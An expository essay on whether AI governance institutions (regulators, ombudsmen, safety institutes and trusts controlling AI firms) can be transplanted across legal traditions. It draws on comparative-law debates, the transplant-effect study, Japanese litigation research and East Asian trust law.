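# Whether AI governance institutions transfer across legal traditions and cultures

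## Legal traditions, legal transplants and the AI bodies in question

AI governance means the laws, organisations and procedures through which people direct and restrain the development and use of artificial intelligence. Many of the bodies that reformers propose are modelled on older institutions. English lawyers developed the trust, in which a trustee holds property for beneficiaries or for a stated purpose. The independent regulatory commission developed in the United States. Sweden created the ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints, usually against public bodies, and can recommend remedies but not order them. Anyone who sets up an AI body on one of these models in another country is attempting a legal transplant, the transfer of a rule or institution from one legal system to another.

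Comparative lawyers have argued about legal transplants for half a century. Their examples come from divorce, contracts and trade unions, but they disagree more generally about what an institution needs from the law and society around it.

### Common law and civil law

A legal tradition is a family of legal systems with shared origins and methods. The two best known, the common law and the civil law, are easiest to tell apart by who develops the law and how. In the common law, which began in England, judges develop much of the law case by case. In the civil law of continental Europe and the countries that borrowed from it, legislators set out the law in written codes and scholars work out how the parts fit together.

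The difference goes back to how lawyers trained. Graziadei (2006), in *Comparative Law as the Study of Transplants and Receptions*, traces the continental side to Bologna, where around 1070 scholars began to study Roman law as an ideal model, although no ruler had put it in force. Universities then trained generations of judges, administrators and advocates on Roman texts. In England, most lawyers in the central courts had trained as practitioners. France enacted its civil code much later, in 1804, and Napoleon's armies took it across Europe. Many countries kept some version of it after his defeat, partly because much of it was already familiar.

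Lawyers in the two traditions also reason differently. *Legal Irritants* (Teubner, 1998) gives the example of good faith, a broad duty of fair dealing between the parties to a contract. German judges and professors developed one open-ended clause into an elaborate system of doctrines. Teubner expected British judges to handle the same clause by sorting real situations (landlord and tenant, doctor and patient, carrier and shipper) and arguing from one to the next.

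The difference between common-law and civil-law systems is a matter of degree. Common-law countries pass statutes constantly, and civil-law judges can be inventive. Graziadei notes that French courts built a system of strict liability (liability without proof of fault) on a code article that gives it very little support.

Many countries fit neither description well. China and Vietnam have continental-style codes, but a ruling Communist party directs the state that writes and applies them. In Islamic legal systems, part of the law comes from religious sources, and legislators may combine this law with Western codes, as Egypt's did in the civil code of 1949. Scotland, South Africa, Quebec and Louisiana mix civil law with common law. The legal theorist Twining once drew a map that assigned every national system more or less fully to one of the two big families, but he later called it naive.

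### Four views of legal borrowing

In his map, Twining assumed borrowing on a huge scale. Everyone in the debate accepts that countries copy each other's laws, but they disagree about what the copying achieves. *Rechtstransplantate als Instrument der Rechtsreform und -transformation* recounts that Alan Watson and Otto Kahn-Freund introduced the word "transplant" to the discussion in 1974, within a few months of each other. They drew very different lessons from it.

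*Legal Transplants* (Watson, 1993), the second edition of a 1974 book by a historian of Roman law, argues against the old idea that a people's law expresses its spirit, which would make borrowing rare. Watson finds borrowing everywhere, from the ancient Near East to modern New Zealand. One set of rules on married couples' property passed from the Visigoths to Spain, then to California, and from there to other western states. He concludes that most law operates in a society very different from the one that first made it. "Borrowing, even mindless, is the name of the legal game", he wrote (quoted in Siems, 2018, *Malicious legal transplants*). He thinks this happens because lawyers have to argue from authority, so they would rather adopt an existing rule than invent one.

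Watson's historical evidence is impressive, but most of it concerns private law, the rules that govern dealings between citizens. Teubner cites work by the legal scholar William Ewald on the American Revolution, which roughly confirms Watson's findings for private law but contradicts them for public law, where politics drove the changes. Most AI oversight bodies belong to public law. Watson's evidence also mainly shows that borrowed rules last, not that they do what the borrower wanted.

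Legrand argues in *A impossibilidade de "transplantes jurídicos"*, the Portuguese version of an article he published in English in 1997, that strictly speaking no legal transplant has ever happened. In his view, a rule must mean something, so its meaning is part of the rule. The words supply some of that meaning, and the people who interpret them supply the rest from assumptions they absorbed from their culture, mostly without noticing. He thinks an English child is a common lawyer in the making long before considering law school. For a rule to move, its words and meaning would have to move together. But interpreters in the new country bring their own assumptions and give the words a new meaning, which makes it a different rule. At best, only "a meaningless form of words" moves, in a phrase of Legrand's that the New Zealand law lecturer Jamieson quotes.

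Teubner calls Legrand's view exciting but raises some awkward questions about it. Legrand has to explain why Western countries have taken over many institutions from one another quickly and smoothly, and his claims about whole cultures go far beyond the detailed evidence he gives for them. Watson replied that he had never denied that a rule changes when it moves, and that he and Legrand were using "transplant" in different senses. That seems right, and it means they disagree less than it appears. Both accept that people copy legal texts across borders and that the copies change. Legrand's point still matters to anyone drafting a statute, because a word like "independent" or "trustee" is quick to copy, but readers in the new country will understand it in the light of the independent bodies and trustees they already know.

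Kahn-Freund (1974), in *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law*, asked how a lawmaker can tell beforehand whether a foreign institution will work. He placed legal institutions on a range between a carburettor, which works in another car if it is fitted properly, and a kidney, which another body may reject. Montesquieu, the eighteenth-century French philosopher, had thought nearly all laws would be hard to transfer because they depended on climate, soil, trade, religion, manners and the form of government. Kahn-Freund replied that industry, cities and mass media had reduced most of these differences, at least among developed countries, while political differences had grown. He concluded that lawmakers should examine how far an institution depends on the distribution of power in its home country. This included both the constitution and the influence of organised groups that share in government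 without holding office, such as businesses, unions, churches and the legal profession.

Kahn-Freund's best example was divorce. England had just taken even details of its new divorce law from Australia and New Zealand, although family law ought to be among the hardest to move because it is so close to religion and custom. Neighbouring Ireland prohibited divorce in its constitution, which he attributed to the political power of the Catholic hierarchy. In court procedure, by contrast, similar societies rejected each other's arrangements. Liberals in nineteenth-century France and Germany imported the English jury, but the legal profession hated it. Both countries eventually replaced it with panels on which judges and lay people sit together, and there seems to have been little objection.

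The case most relevant to AI regulators comes from American labour law. The National Labor Relations Board, an independent commission, decides which union an employer must recognise. Kahn-Freund considered this a policy decision, which the executive in a presidential system can hand to a commission or a court. In a parliamentary system, ministers answer to the legislature for policy. Britain's Industrial Relations Act of 1971 gave a similar decision to a court, and so took a political choice away from the ministers whom Parliament could hold responsible for it. Kahn-Freund thought it would be close to a miracle if the Act's American borrowings worked. He was speaking in 1973, when the Act was two years old, so this was partly a forecast.

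Kahn-Freund accepted that institutions that allocate power sometimes transfer to other countries. Many continental countries copied the Conseil d'État, the French body that reviews the legality of administrative action, and Britain's industrial tribunals followed a continental pattern of labour courts. These examples are a difficulty for his argument, because administrative courts allocate power just as juries do, yet they transferred "given favourable conditions". He called his own answer tentative and incomplete, and it is easier to identify the power structure behind a failure afterwards than to predict which power structures will matter.

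Teubner keeps the idea that law depends on particular parts of society and drops the emphasis on politics, which he thinks reflects the Cold War. Some law depends much more closely on the economy, or on technology or medicine. He also wants to drop the transplant metaphor, because it allows only two outcomes, rejection and acceptance, and suggests that an accepted organ goes on doing its old job. He prefers to call an imported rule a "legal irritant", because it sets off changes in its surroundings and also changes itself.

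Teubner's test case was a European directive on consumer contracts that brought good faith into British law, where judges had recently dismissed the idea as "unworkable in practice". In Germany, good faith had developed alongside long-term cooperation between firms, their banks and their employees. German courts used it, for instance, to make the parties to a long-term contract renegotiate when circumstances changed. British firms relied on short-term finance and faced stiff competition, and Teubner thought they would be indifferent to duties of cooperation. He guessed that British judges would turn the clause into a limit on what powerful companies may do to the people and firms that depend on them. Companies would then adjust for commercial reasons, which would put new pressure on the law, and the process would repeat until both settled down. This too was a prediction, and his article argues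 for it mostly from the differences between the two economies. But if he is even roughly right, asking whether a copied institution has "taken" is too crude, because a regulator could survive for decades in its new country while doing a job that nobody planned.

### Wording, organisation and effect

People use "transplant" for very different amounts of law. *Terminology Matters* (Ferreri and DiMatteo, 2020) describes a scale from a whole tradition (the United States taking over English common law) through a national code (Turkey adopting the Swiss one) down to a single term. For oversight bodies, it helps to separate three things a country might import: the wording of the law, the organisation the law sets up (its offices, staff and powers), and the organisation's effect on how people behave.

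A country can easily adopt a foreign law without its people following it. Turkey took over the entire Swiss Civil Code, but anthropologists cited by Kahn-Freund found that villagers had rejected its family law. The same wording can also come to support different law because judges in the original country change how they read it. French judges developed strict liability from a code article that Italy and the Netherlands also adopted, while Italian and Dutch judges stayed closer to the text.

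A country can also copy an institution without reproducing its effect. The British Act of 1971 included a register of trade unions that drew partly on Australia's. Australian unions had to register to take full part in the country's arbitration system. Britain rejected compulsory arbitration, so its unions lacked that reason to register. Kahn-Freund thought no comparative lawyer had any right to be surprised when that part of the Act did not work.

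Even a transplant that takes full effect may be bad. Siems gives the example of the Indian Penal Code of 1860, through which British rulers criminalized homosexual acts that had previously carried no criminal penalty in India. Other colonies adopted the provision, and many kept it after independence.

A country can also get the same effect without copying the wording or the organisation. Comparative lawyers use the term "functional equivalent" for a different institution that does the same job in another legal system. In France, for example, separate administrative courts check whether officials act lawfully, while in England the ordinary courts do this. A reformer who takes this approach starts with the job and looks for a local institution that could do it.

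Teubner objects that this assumes every country has the same problem to solve, and he argues that German and British contract law were dealing with different ones. The assumption seems safer for AI than for contracts, since developers release the same model, with the same technical faults, in many countries at once. It seems less safe for the politics of oversight, because an AI regulator may mainly need protection from ministers in one country and from a single dominant company in another.

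### The AI bodies

The practical question for five kinds of AI body is what a country must already have for them to work there.

A company-controlling trust holds shares or voting rights in an AI developer and uses them, typically by choosing directors, to keep the company to a stated purpose. It needs a legal system that recognises trusts or has an equivalent such as the foundation, and somebody able and willing to go to court if the trustees neglect that purpose. An AI regulator is a public authority that enforces legal duties on the companies that build or use AI. Kahn-Freund's question applies to an AI regulator almost unchanged: will ministers, legislators and industry tolerate decisions they dislike?

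An AI ombudsman would investigate complaints from people who believe that an AI system, or an organisation using one, has treated them wrongly. Since an ombudsman can only recommend, the people at fault need some reason to comply, whether law, publicity or habit. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI models, whatever its official name. It needs access to the models, staff who can test them, and someone with the power to act on what they find. International bodies bring states together to agree on rules or standards for AI, and sometimes to check whether members follow them. To make an agreement binding on companies, they depend on each member state's courts and agencies, which may belong to any of the traditions described above.

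## Why a copied institution works in one country and not in another

An AI ombudsman has nothing to do unless people complain. An AI regulator will struggle to enforce its rules if judges cannot follow its reasoning and companies' lawyers have never read the statute. Like law in general, each of the five bodies depends on people outside it. The best attempts to explain why a foreign institution works in one country and fails in another start with those people.

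### How a copied law comes into use

*Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard, 2001) gives the clearest account, in terms of demand and supply. For there to be demand, people have to find a law useful enough to bring their problems to it, which then gives them a reason to want decent courts and agencies and to pay for them. The supply comes from judges, lawyers and officials, who have to decide cases the drafters didn't foresee and improve the law where it works badly.

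Neither side works unless people understand the law. Berkowitz and colleagues give the example of a very simple rule, "do not steal". Its wording does not settle whether it is theft to graze too many animals on shared land, to take something and mean to return it later, or to pick up something that its owner seems to have abandoned. Judges in the rule's home country rely on ideas about property that they share with the people who appear before them. Judges elsewhere may hold different ideas, or may have to apply the rule to communal land that its drafters never considered. This is close to Legrand's point about meaning, but the conclusion is milder, because people can learn what a foreign rule is for and lawmakers can change the rule to suit what people already know.

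If neither happens, the problem can reinforce itself. When officials apply a law in ways that make little sense to the public, people trust those officials less and settle disputes some other way. Judges then get little practice with the law, and the government has little reason to spend money on it.

In early twentieth-century China, many firms called themselves limited liability companies but remained unincorporated family businesses. They raised most of their money through relatives, and family ties ensured that people kept their promises, so there was little demand for a legal form that helps firms raise money from strangers.

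Colombia had few people who could work with the law when it copied Spain's 1829 commercial code almost blindly. Its legislators left out the rule that new corporations need state approval, which most of Europe still had. They adopted the rule from Chilean law at the end of the century, after most other countries had relaxed it. The legislative records contain no reason for either change. Berkowitz and colleagues suspect that, with the legal profession undeveloped, nobody had thought about what the provisions would do.

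Japan took about thirty years to develop its legal codes. It reorganised its courts in the 1870s and let judges bring in Western rules piece by piece. Early drafts followed French law, but the final versions relied mainly on German law and left considerable room for local custom.

An AI law would have to go through the same stages. Someone refused a loan by an automated system must know they can complain and think it worth the trouble. An official must then be able to tell whether the system did anything wrong. Copying a foreign statute creates the right to complain but does not meet these other conditions.

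### A test on 49 countries

Berkowitz and colleagues tested their account on 49 non-socialist countries. They counted ten as countries of origin, which had developed their formal law largely by themselves: the United Kingdom, the United States, France, Germany, Austria, Switzerland, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. The other 39 had received theirs from abroad, mostly in the nineteenth century. They classed a receiving country as a "receptive transplant" if, when the foreign law arrived, the country adapted it to local conditions or its people already knew the law's basic principles. Eleven countries qualified, and they classed the other 28 as unreceptive.

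To measure how well legal institutions worked, which they call legality, the authors used five survey ratings from the years 1980 to 1995. Each runs from zero to ten, and higher is better. The ratings rise and fall together, so the authors combined them into one index. They took the weights from principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted sum which preserves as much as possible of the difference between countries:

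Legality = 0.381 × efficiency of the judiciary + 0.578 × rule of law + 0.503 × absence of corruption + 0.347 × low risk of expropriation + 0.384 × low risk that the government repudiates contracts

This sum keeps 84.6% of the variation in the five ratings. A country rated a perfect ten on all five would score just under 22. The scores ranged from 8.5 to 21.9, with an average of 16 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 4.3.

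The next step was a regression, which estimates how much legality differs with each characteristic when the others stay the same. The characteristics were the two kinds of transplant, the legal family (English, French, German or Scandinavian) and membership of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Those with no clear association with legality were dropped one at a time until three remained. A later regression used three different ratings from 1997–98, which produce an index on another scale.

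| Characteristic | Points of legality, 1980–95 | In standard deviations | Points of legality, 1997–98 | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreceptive transplant | −3.017 | −0.70 | −1.482 | −0.87 |
| French legal family | −2.060 | −0.48 | −0.601 | −0.35 |
| OECD member | +4.271 | +0.99 | +1.229 | +0.72 |

On the first index, a country outside the OECD that received English or German law well has a predicted score of 16.7. An unreceptive transplant lowers the prediction by 3.0 and French law lowers it by another 2.1, to about 11.7. Peru, Colombia, Indonesia and the Philippines have both features, and all four were in the bottom fifth of the sample.

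Countries with lower legality also had lower incomes. In a second regression, each extra point of legality went with an extra 0.329 in the natural logarithm of national income per head. Unreceptive transplants score about three points lower on legality, which corresponds to income about 63% lower (0.329 × −3.017 ≈ −0.99, and e^−0.99 ≈ 0.37). Colombia's income per head was $1,400 in 1994, and Berkowitz and colleagues calculated that it would have been roughly $3,785 with a receptive transplant. They found no sign that unreceptive transplants lowered income except through legality, and they warned governments not to expect legal reform to raise incomes quickly.

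The 11 receptive transplants scored no differently from the countries of origin once the regression controlled for legal family and OECD membership. This is the study's most encouraging result for anyone designing an institution, because importing law did no visible harm in itself.

The receptive and unreceptive countries differed in how well their courts and officials worked, which can't be learned from reading their statutes. The unreceptive countries' statutes were not noticeably worse. On an index of shareholder protection, the receptive countries averaged 3.27 and the unreceptive ones 2.89. On creditor protection, the unreceptive countries scored higher, by 2.58 to 1.91. Neither gap was statistically significant.

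### Reasons for caution

Much depends on how the 39 transplants were coded. The coders were judging events a century or more old, in countries whose later success or failure they already knew. Some of the coding looks debatable. An 1844 ordinance applied English law in Hong Kong except where local circumstances made it inappropriate. That sounds like adaptation, but Hong Kong counts as unreceptive, as do Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. Japan counts as receptive because it adapted what it took. Yet *Kawashima and the changing focus on Japanese legal consciousness* reports Hideo Tanaka's complaint that lawyers often introduced foreign laws and doctrines uncritically, without looking at how they worked abroad.

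The paper also tests some doubtful classifications. Recoding Mexico, Spain and Portugal as half receptive increased the coefficient for unreceptive transplants slightly, to −3.465. Moving the United States, Finland and Norway from the countries of origin to the receptive transplants did not change the main result, but it could hardly have done so, because the regression no longer distinguished between those two groups.

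The ratings are also subjective. Legality and income per head correlate at 0.91, which may be partly because raters assume that rich countries have good courts and partly because rich countries can afford them. Either would make 63% an overestimate of a bad transplant's effect on income. The 1997–98 ratings give a similar figure, about 59%, but the same doubt applies to them.

The OECD variable is a bigger problem. Of the 21 countries of origin and receptive transplants, 18 belonged to the OECD, compared with only four of the 28 unreceptive transplants. The regression therefore relies largely on seven exceptions to separate the effect of receptivity from that of membership. Argentina, Chile and Israel were receptive but outside the OECD, while Greece, Portugal, Spain and Turkey were unreceptive but members. Berkowitz and colleagues suggest that bad transplants kept countries poor and therefore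 out of the OECD, in which case the true gap would be larger than three points. They also deny that membership is just a proxy for wealth, because it had no link with income once they controlled for legality. That was true with the first set of ratings, but with the second set membership was directly linked to income.

The finding about receptive transplants also needs care, because with only 11 such countries, a real difference from the countries of origin could easily have gone unnoticed. The 11 were also receptive for very different reasons. Australia, Canada and New Zealand qualified because settlers brought English law with them and took power from the people who already lived there, which doesn't show how to transfer an AI regulator. Belgium and Ireland also qualified on familiarity alone. Italy and the Netherlands adapted French law that they already knew. Only Argentina, Chile, Israel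 and Japan made unfamiliar law work by adapting it.

Four countries are a weak basis for general advice, but the link between unreceptive transplants and weak legal institutions held in every check the authors ran, and it fits what is known about cases like Colombia. It seems reasonable to trust the direction of the effect but to put little trust in its estimated size.

### Does the legal family matter?

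The study was partly a reply to four economists, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes, Shleifer and Vishny, who had studied the same 49 countries in 1997 and 1998. They scored how well each country's statutes protected investors. Common-law countries averaged 4.00 for shareholder protection, Scandinavian countries 3.00, and countries with French or German law 2.33. Common-law countries also scored highest for creditor protection, with 3.11 against 1.58 for French-law countries. After adjusting for income, the economists found that enforcement was weaker in French-law countries too. Some readers concluded that poor countries should import the common law.

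Berkowitz and colleagues found that legal families alone explained legality much less well than legal families and transplant type together. German law seemed to bring higher incomes with the first set of ratings, but this advantage disappeared with the second. French law, however, was associated with lower legality in both sets of results, though the second estimate was only marginally significant.

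Both teams had to assign every country to a legal family, and Bakardjieva Engelbrekt notes that this is difficult when countries have borrowed from several places. For instance, La Porta and his colleagues put Thailand in the English family, while Berkowitz and colleagues put it mainly in the French.

A later re-test did more damage to the original claim that one legal family has better investor law. Spamann (2010), in *The "Antidirector Rights Index" Revisited*, went back to the legal sources and corrected the shareholder scores of 33 out of 46 countries. With the corrected scores, common-law countries no longer scored higher on shareholder protection. The transplant effect has its own problems, but it never depended on those scores.

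A civil-law country that wants an American-style AI commission therefore has more reason to worry about who would use the commission and who would work there than about the model's common-law origin, which is no strong reason to give up the idea.

### Culture, cost and politics in Japan

When people do not use a law, reformers need to know why. People may disapprove of using it or find it too expensive, or their government may prefer that they not use it. The longest debate about this concerns Japan, where people bring few lawsuits by American standards.

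The debate over litigation in Japan began with a short essay by the legal sociologist Takeyoshi Kawashima in 1963. As Feldman (2007) shows in *Law, Culture, and Conflict*, Kawashima thought that people avoid litigation in every society, and he noted that lawsuits in Japan took time and money and that the courts awarded little. He then turned to culture, which he gave the most weight. He thought that a judge who applies the same rule to everyone fits badly into a society built on deference and flexible social roles. He also expected lawsuits to increase as Japan modernised. Most readers took him to mean only that Japanese people dislike lawsuits because their culture values harmony.

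John Haley, an American scholar of Japanese law, replied in 1978 with an article called "The Myth of the Reluctant Litigant". He argued that people who really dislike going to court should be willing to settle for less than a court would give them, and he did not think the Japanese were. He also found that, between 1890 and 1974, lawsuits were more common before 1937 than in the later decades, which counts against the idea that an ancient aversion was slowly wearing off. But in *The Role of the Courts in Economic Development*, Nakabayashi and Okazaki (2011) found that industrialisation increased the demand for civil lawsuits in prewar Japan, which supports part of Kawashima's forecast.

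Haley's own explanation was that lawsuits were slow and expensive because Japan had so few lawyers and judges. According to Ramseyer's *John Haley and the American Discovery of Japanese Law*, Haley attributed the shortage of lawyers to the government failing almost everyone who took the examination. In a typical year about 20,000 people took it and 500 passed. *Litigation or Litigiousness* (Colombo and Shimizu, 2016) reports that Japan still had only one lawyer for every 3,786 people in 2013, compared with one for every 1,165 in France and one for every 269 in the United States. Japan had one judge for about every 44,000 people, and Germany had one for about every 4,000.

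Ramseyer offered another explanation. He argued that Japanese courts are so predictable that both sides can work out who would win and settle on that basis. He and a colleague found that settlements after traffic accidents came close to what the courts would have awarded. By Haley's test, this counts against the cultural explanation, at least for traffic accidents.

*The Unreluctant Litigant* (Ginsburg and Hoetker, 2006) compares Japan's 47 prefectures between 1986 and 2001, when new lawsuits in the district courts rose from about 112,000 a year to 146,000. Japan began to admit more lawyers in the 1990s, and in 1998 it introduced more concentrated trials and made it easier to obtain documents from the other side. Lawyers may move to places where litigation is already common, so the paper uses a statistical method intended to correct for this. It estimates that each extra lawyer led to about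 two more lawsuits a year and each extra judge to about 21. By its estimate, the new lawyers, the new judges and the procedural reform together accounted for about 20,000 of the lawsuits in 2001. Lawsuits also became more common where incomes fell, probably because people are less patient with a business partner in bad times.

Ginsburg and Hoetker found no support for a cultural explanation, but their test was weak. They checked whether people in Tokyo, Osaka and Kyoto sued more than people elsewhere, on the theory that modern city life weakens traditional attitudes, and they admit that this may be a poor measure of culture. A study of change also can't rule culture out. A constant attitude cannot explain why lawsuits increased, but it could still be part of the reason there were so few to begin with.

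In January 2006, Japan's Supreme Court ruled that moneylenders had to pay back interest above the legal limit, which gave borrowers who sued an excellent chance of winning. Colombo and Shimizu show that new civil cases rose from 488,000 in 2005 to 894,000 in 2009, then fell to 564,000 by 2012, after a new statute had dealt with the problem. They attribute the surge largely to these borrowers. The national attitude to lawsuits is unlikely to have changed and then changed back within seven years.

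Cost seems to explain more than culture, but it was partly a political decision. For most of the postwar period, the justice ministry, the Supreme Court and the bar federation together controlled entry to the legal profession. Haley thought Japan's governing elites had kept courts weak because lawsuits threatened an order based on obedience to superiors. The procedural reform of 1998 went ahead partly because the leading business associations had started to want better courts. Some lawyers, who charged for each appearance and so gained from long trials, opposed it. Kahn-Freund told lawmakers to look for organised groups like these.

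The political explanation can be overstated. If officials had kept lawsuits down by steering people into mediation, mediation would probably have shrunk as lawsuits grew, but Ginsburg and Hoetker found that both increased. Traffic accident centres handled about 22,000 cases in 1989 and 40,000 in 2002, while traffic lawsuits in the lower courts rose from 4,260 to 6,712.

Feldman doubts, probably rightly, that anyone can completely separate culture from institutions, because people build institutions out of the assumptions they grew up with, and those institutions then shape the next generation's assumptions. But Japan doubled its number of new lawyers in ten years, and nobody knows how to change a national attitude that quickly. If few people complain to a new AI ombudsman, it makes sense to look first at how long a complaint takes and what the person gets from it.

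### Diplomats' parking tickets

In Japan, culture and institutions varied together, but *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) examines a case in which people from many cultures faced the same institution. Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity meant that nobody could make United Nations diplomats in New York pay their parking tickets. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, they left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, with fines of over $18 million. Because all the diplomats faced the same rule and the same lack of punishment, Fisman and Miguel took differences in unpaid tickets between countries as evidence of the norms that diplomats had brought from home.

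Kuwait's mission ran up 249 unpaid tickets per diplomat per year and Egypt's 141, while the missions of Sweden, Norway, Japan and Canada had none. Fisman and Miguel compared these figures with an index of corruption in each country, allowing for the size of the mission. A drop in corruption from a level like Nigeria's to one like Norway's was associated with about 80% fewer unpaid tickets. There were many exceptions. Kuwait scored better on corruption than most countries, and the Colombian and Ecuadorian missions had no unpaid tickets although their countries scored badly.

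In October 2002 the city gained the power to take away the diplomatic licence plates of cars with three or more unpaid tickets. The average mission left about 196 tickets unpaid each year before the change and fewer than four a year over the next three years, a fall of about 98%. Kuwait's unpaid tickets fell from 249 per diplomat to 0.15. Part of the decline followed the attacks of September 2001, but the much larger drop came with the new penalty.

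Home norms still mattered after the crackdown. Diplomats from more corrupt countries still had more unpaid tickets, and the proportional difference was about the same as before, but the numbers were now tiny. Norms were also less firm than they appeared from the spotless records. Before the crackdown, diplomats left more tickets unpaid the longer they stayed in New York, and the proportional increase was fastest among those from the least corrupt countries.

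The diplomats in Fisman and Miguel's study lived under New York's own institutions, with traffic police who wrote tickets and a finance department that kept records. In a country that copies a foreign regulator, the officials come from the same society as the people they regulate and may share their norms about favours and bribes. The study therefore does not establish that enforcement matters more than culture, or that any country can have a working regulator if it sets the right penalties. Fisman and Miguel also warn that in many poorer countries a new law does not always lead to more enforcement.

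An AI developer that conceals a worrying test result is also much harder to catch than a driver who parks illegally. When violations are hard to detect, a regulator has to rely more on people who would obey the rules or report a problem without the threat of a penalty.

### Copying the form without the function

Governments sometimes set up bodies that enforce very little and keep them going for years. *Building State Capability* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2017) explains this as "isomorphic mimicry", by analogy with harmless snakes that avoid predators because they have the colouring of venomous ones. A government that cannot yet do what a good regulator does can still pass the statute, open the office and publish a strategy. If foreign donors and lenders judge it by those things, it gets much of the reward without regulating well.

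The arrangement can last because it suits almost everyone involved. Donors can report a completed reform, and managers take less risk by following international best practice than by trying something local that might work better. Andrews and his co-authors also describe how reformers give new organisations tasks that would strain an experienced agency, so the organisations fail before they have learned anything. They recommend starting with a problem that local people want to solve, trying small changes, and keeping the ones that help. The resulting organisation may not look much like the foreign model.

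Mimicry is a persuasive description of many failed reforms, but the idea is easy to apply too widely. Berkowitz and colleagues note that Russia imported the most sophisticated company law in its region while companies there went on violating shareholders' rights. That looks like mimicry. The Chinese family firms that called themselves limited companies look similar from outside, but they had little use for the legal form. *Legal Origin Theory and the transplant effect* (2018) counts the reasons for a transplant among the factors that decide whether it succeeds. A government that wanted to impress foreigners may have no wish to fix the problem. If firms have little demand for the law, cheaper procedures or a change in the rules might be enough.

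Governments are tempted to imitate AI bodies because so much of what outsiders see is outward form. A government can announce an AI safety institute, appoint a director and send delegates to international meetings before anyone there has tested a model. Staff numbers and published principles are weak evidence of whether the institute works. It is more useful to know which models it has tested and whether any developer changed anything as a result.

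An unused institution can also come into use later. Puchniak notes that for nearly four decades after the war, Japanese shareholders almost never used a right to sue that came from American law. In 1993 the fees for these lawsuits fell sharply, and Ginsburg and Hoetker have no doubt that this encouraged people to sue.

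## Trusts and foundations that control AI companies

An American trust can choose most of the directors of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and a nonprofit foundation has a similar power over Anthropic's rival OpenAI. Whether another country could copy either arrangement depends largely on which legal forms it has and on who can enforce the purpose of a trust or foundation there. A country may also be slow to use a legal form it has imported. Japan enacted a trust law in 1922, but nobody there set up a charitable trust until 1977.

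### How an English trust works

Suppose a woman transfers some shares to her brother as trustee for her young children. He becomes the legal owner, so his name goes on the company's register and he can vote the shares or sell them. But he has to use them for the children, who have what English lawyers call beneficial ownership.

This split in ownership began with medieval landowners who transferred land to friends to hold for their families. If a friend kept the land for himself, the ordinary royal courts could not help, because they recognised only the legal owner. Families turned to the king's chancellor, who ordered the friend to keep his word. Parliament merged the chancellor's court with the ordinary courts in the 1870s but kept the two kinds of ownership.

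The trust protects the children much better than a contract signed by their uncle would. If he goes bankrupt, his creditors cannot take the shares, even though the shares are in his name. If he gives the shares away, the children can usually recover them from the new holder. They generally lose the shares only to a buyer who had no reason to know about the trust.

The children can also ask a court to make their uncle carry out the trust, pay for losses he caused or hand over a secret profit, and the court can replace him. Their mother normally has no further say unless she kept some powers when she set up the trust. English judges worked out the trustee's duties, including loyalty, over several centuries of such disputes.

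English law generally requires that somebody be able to enforce a trust in court. In 1804 Sir William Grant struck down a gift that the Bishop of Durham was to spend on benevolent causes of his choice, saying, "There must be somebody, in whose favour the court can decree performance." Charities are exempt from this rule because the Attorney General, a law officer of the government, can sue on the public's behalf. Other purpose trusts, which serve a purpose rather than beneficiaries, usually fail in England.

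In 1945 the Astor family put nearly all the shares in the *Observer* newspaper's company into a trust that looked a lot like a trust over an AI company. Its purposes included good understanding between nations and the independence of newspapers. A judge held the trust void in 1952, partly because nobody could enforce it and partly because its purposes were too vague. An English lawyer who wanted to put an AI developer's shares in trust for the good of humanity would have to get round that decision. One way would be to make the trust a charity, but it would be hard to present control of a profit-making company as charitable.

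Some places have changed the rule by statute. Jersey and the Cayman Islands allow purpose trusts that have an "enforcer", a person whose job is to hold the trustees to the purpose. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, also allows purpose trusts and lets the founders choose who may enforce them. So even within the common law, a trust like Anthropic's depends on fairly recent legislation in particular places.

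### What became of trusts in East Asia

In most civil-law countries, ownership is a single right that people cannot split between trustee and beneficiary, as they can in English law. A trustee who holds shares owns them outright, the beneficiaries have at most a personal claim against him, and his creditors can claim everything he owns, including the shares. A legislature that wants to allow trusts therefore has to provide for a separate fund that those creditors cannot claim. Quebec's civil code of 1994 has perhaps the neatest solution, a fund that the trustee manages but nobody owns.

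Japan first used trusts in 1905, when a law intended to attract foreign capital to Japanese industry let one trustee hold security on behalf of many bondholders. Hundreds of firms then began to call themselves trust companies, and many were little more than moneylenders. Japan passed trust legislation in 1922 partly to clean up the industry. The drafters relied on India's Trusts Act of 1882 and California's civil code, which had already set out English trust rules as numbered articles, but they adapted those rules. For example, a Japanese beneficiary could not claim to be a second owner of the property but could ask to cancel certain sales the trustee had made in breach of trust.

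The trust succeeded in Japan, though mostly as a financial product. After the war, trust banks collected the public's savings through "loan trusts" and lent the money to heavy industry. Families had less use for trusts, and charitable trusts needed official permission.

Japan's new Trust Act of 2006 allowed purpose trusts, but they can last no more than 20 years. A person who sets one up by contract keeps the right to enforce it, and transitional rules allow only certain well-funded corporations to act as trustee. A trust like Anthropic's could exist in Japan, but only for up to 20 years, and a committee of individuals could not run it.

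Korea based its Trust Act of 1961 on Japan's law of 1922 and rewrote it in 2011, again allowing more kinds of trust. Taiwan passed its own law in 1996, drawing on both Japan's and Korea's. In each country the main users have been banks, property companies and investors. Korean and Taiwanese lawyers already worked with codes related to Japan's, so the wording of its trust law was easy to adopt, and the bias towards financial uses carried over with it.

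China's 2001 Trust Law took a different approach. Under Article 2, the settlor "entrusts" property rights to the trustee. The drafters avoided the word "transfer", and Chinese lawyers still disagree about whether the trustee becomes the owner. Later articles separate the trust property from the settlor's other property and from the trustee's own, so protection from creditors does not depend entirely on who owns it. Registration has been a more practical obstacle, because a trust of land or other registered property takes effect only if it is registered as a trust, and for many years there was no working procedure for doing so. Beijing began a pilot scheme for real estate at the end of 2024.

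The Chinese settlor also keeps much more power than the mother in the English example. Settlors can inspect the accounts and demand a change in how the trustee manages the property. If the trustee misuses the property, they can ask a court to cancel the transaction, and they can dismiss a trustee who commits a serious breach. These powers make sense in a country where few people had reason to hand their wealth to a professional they didn't know, but they are awkward when the trust is supposed to restrain the settlor.

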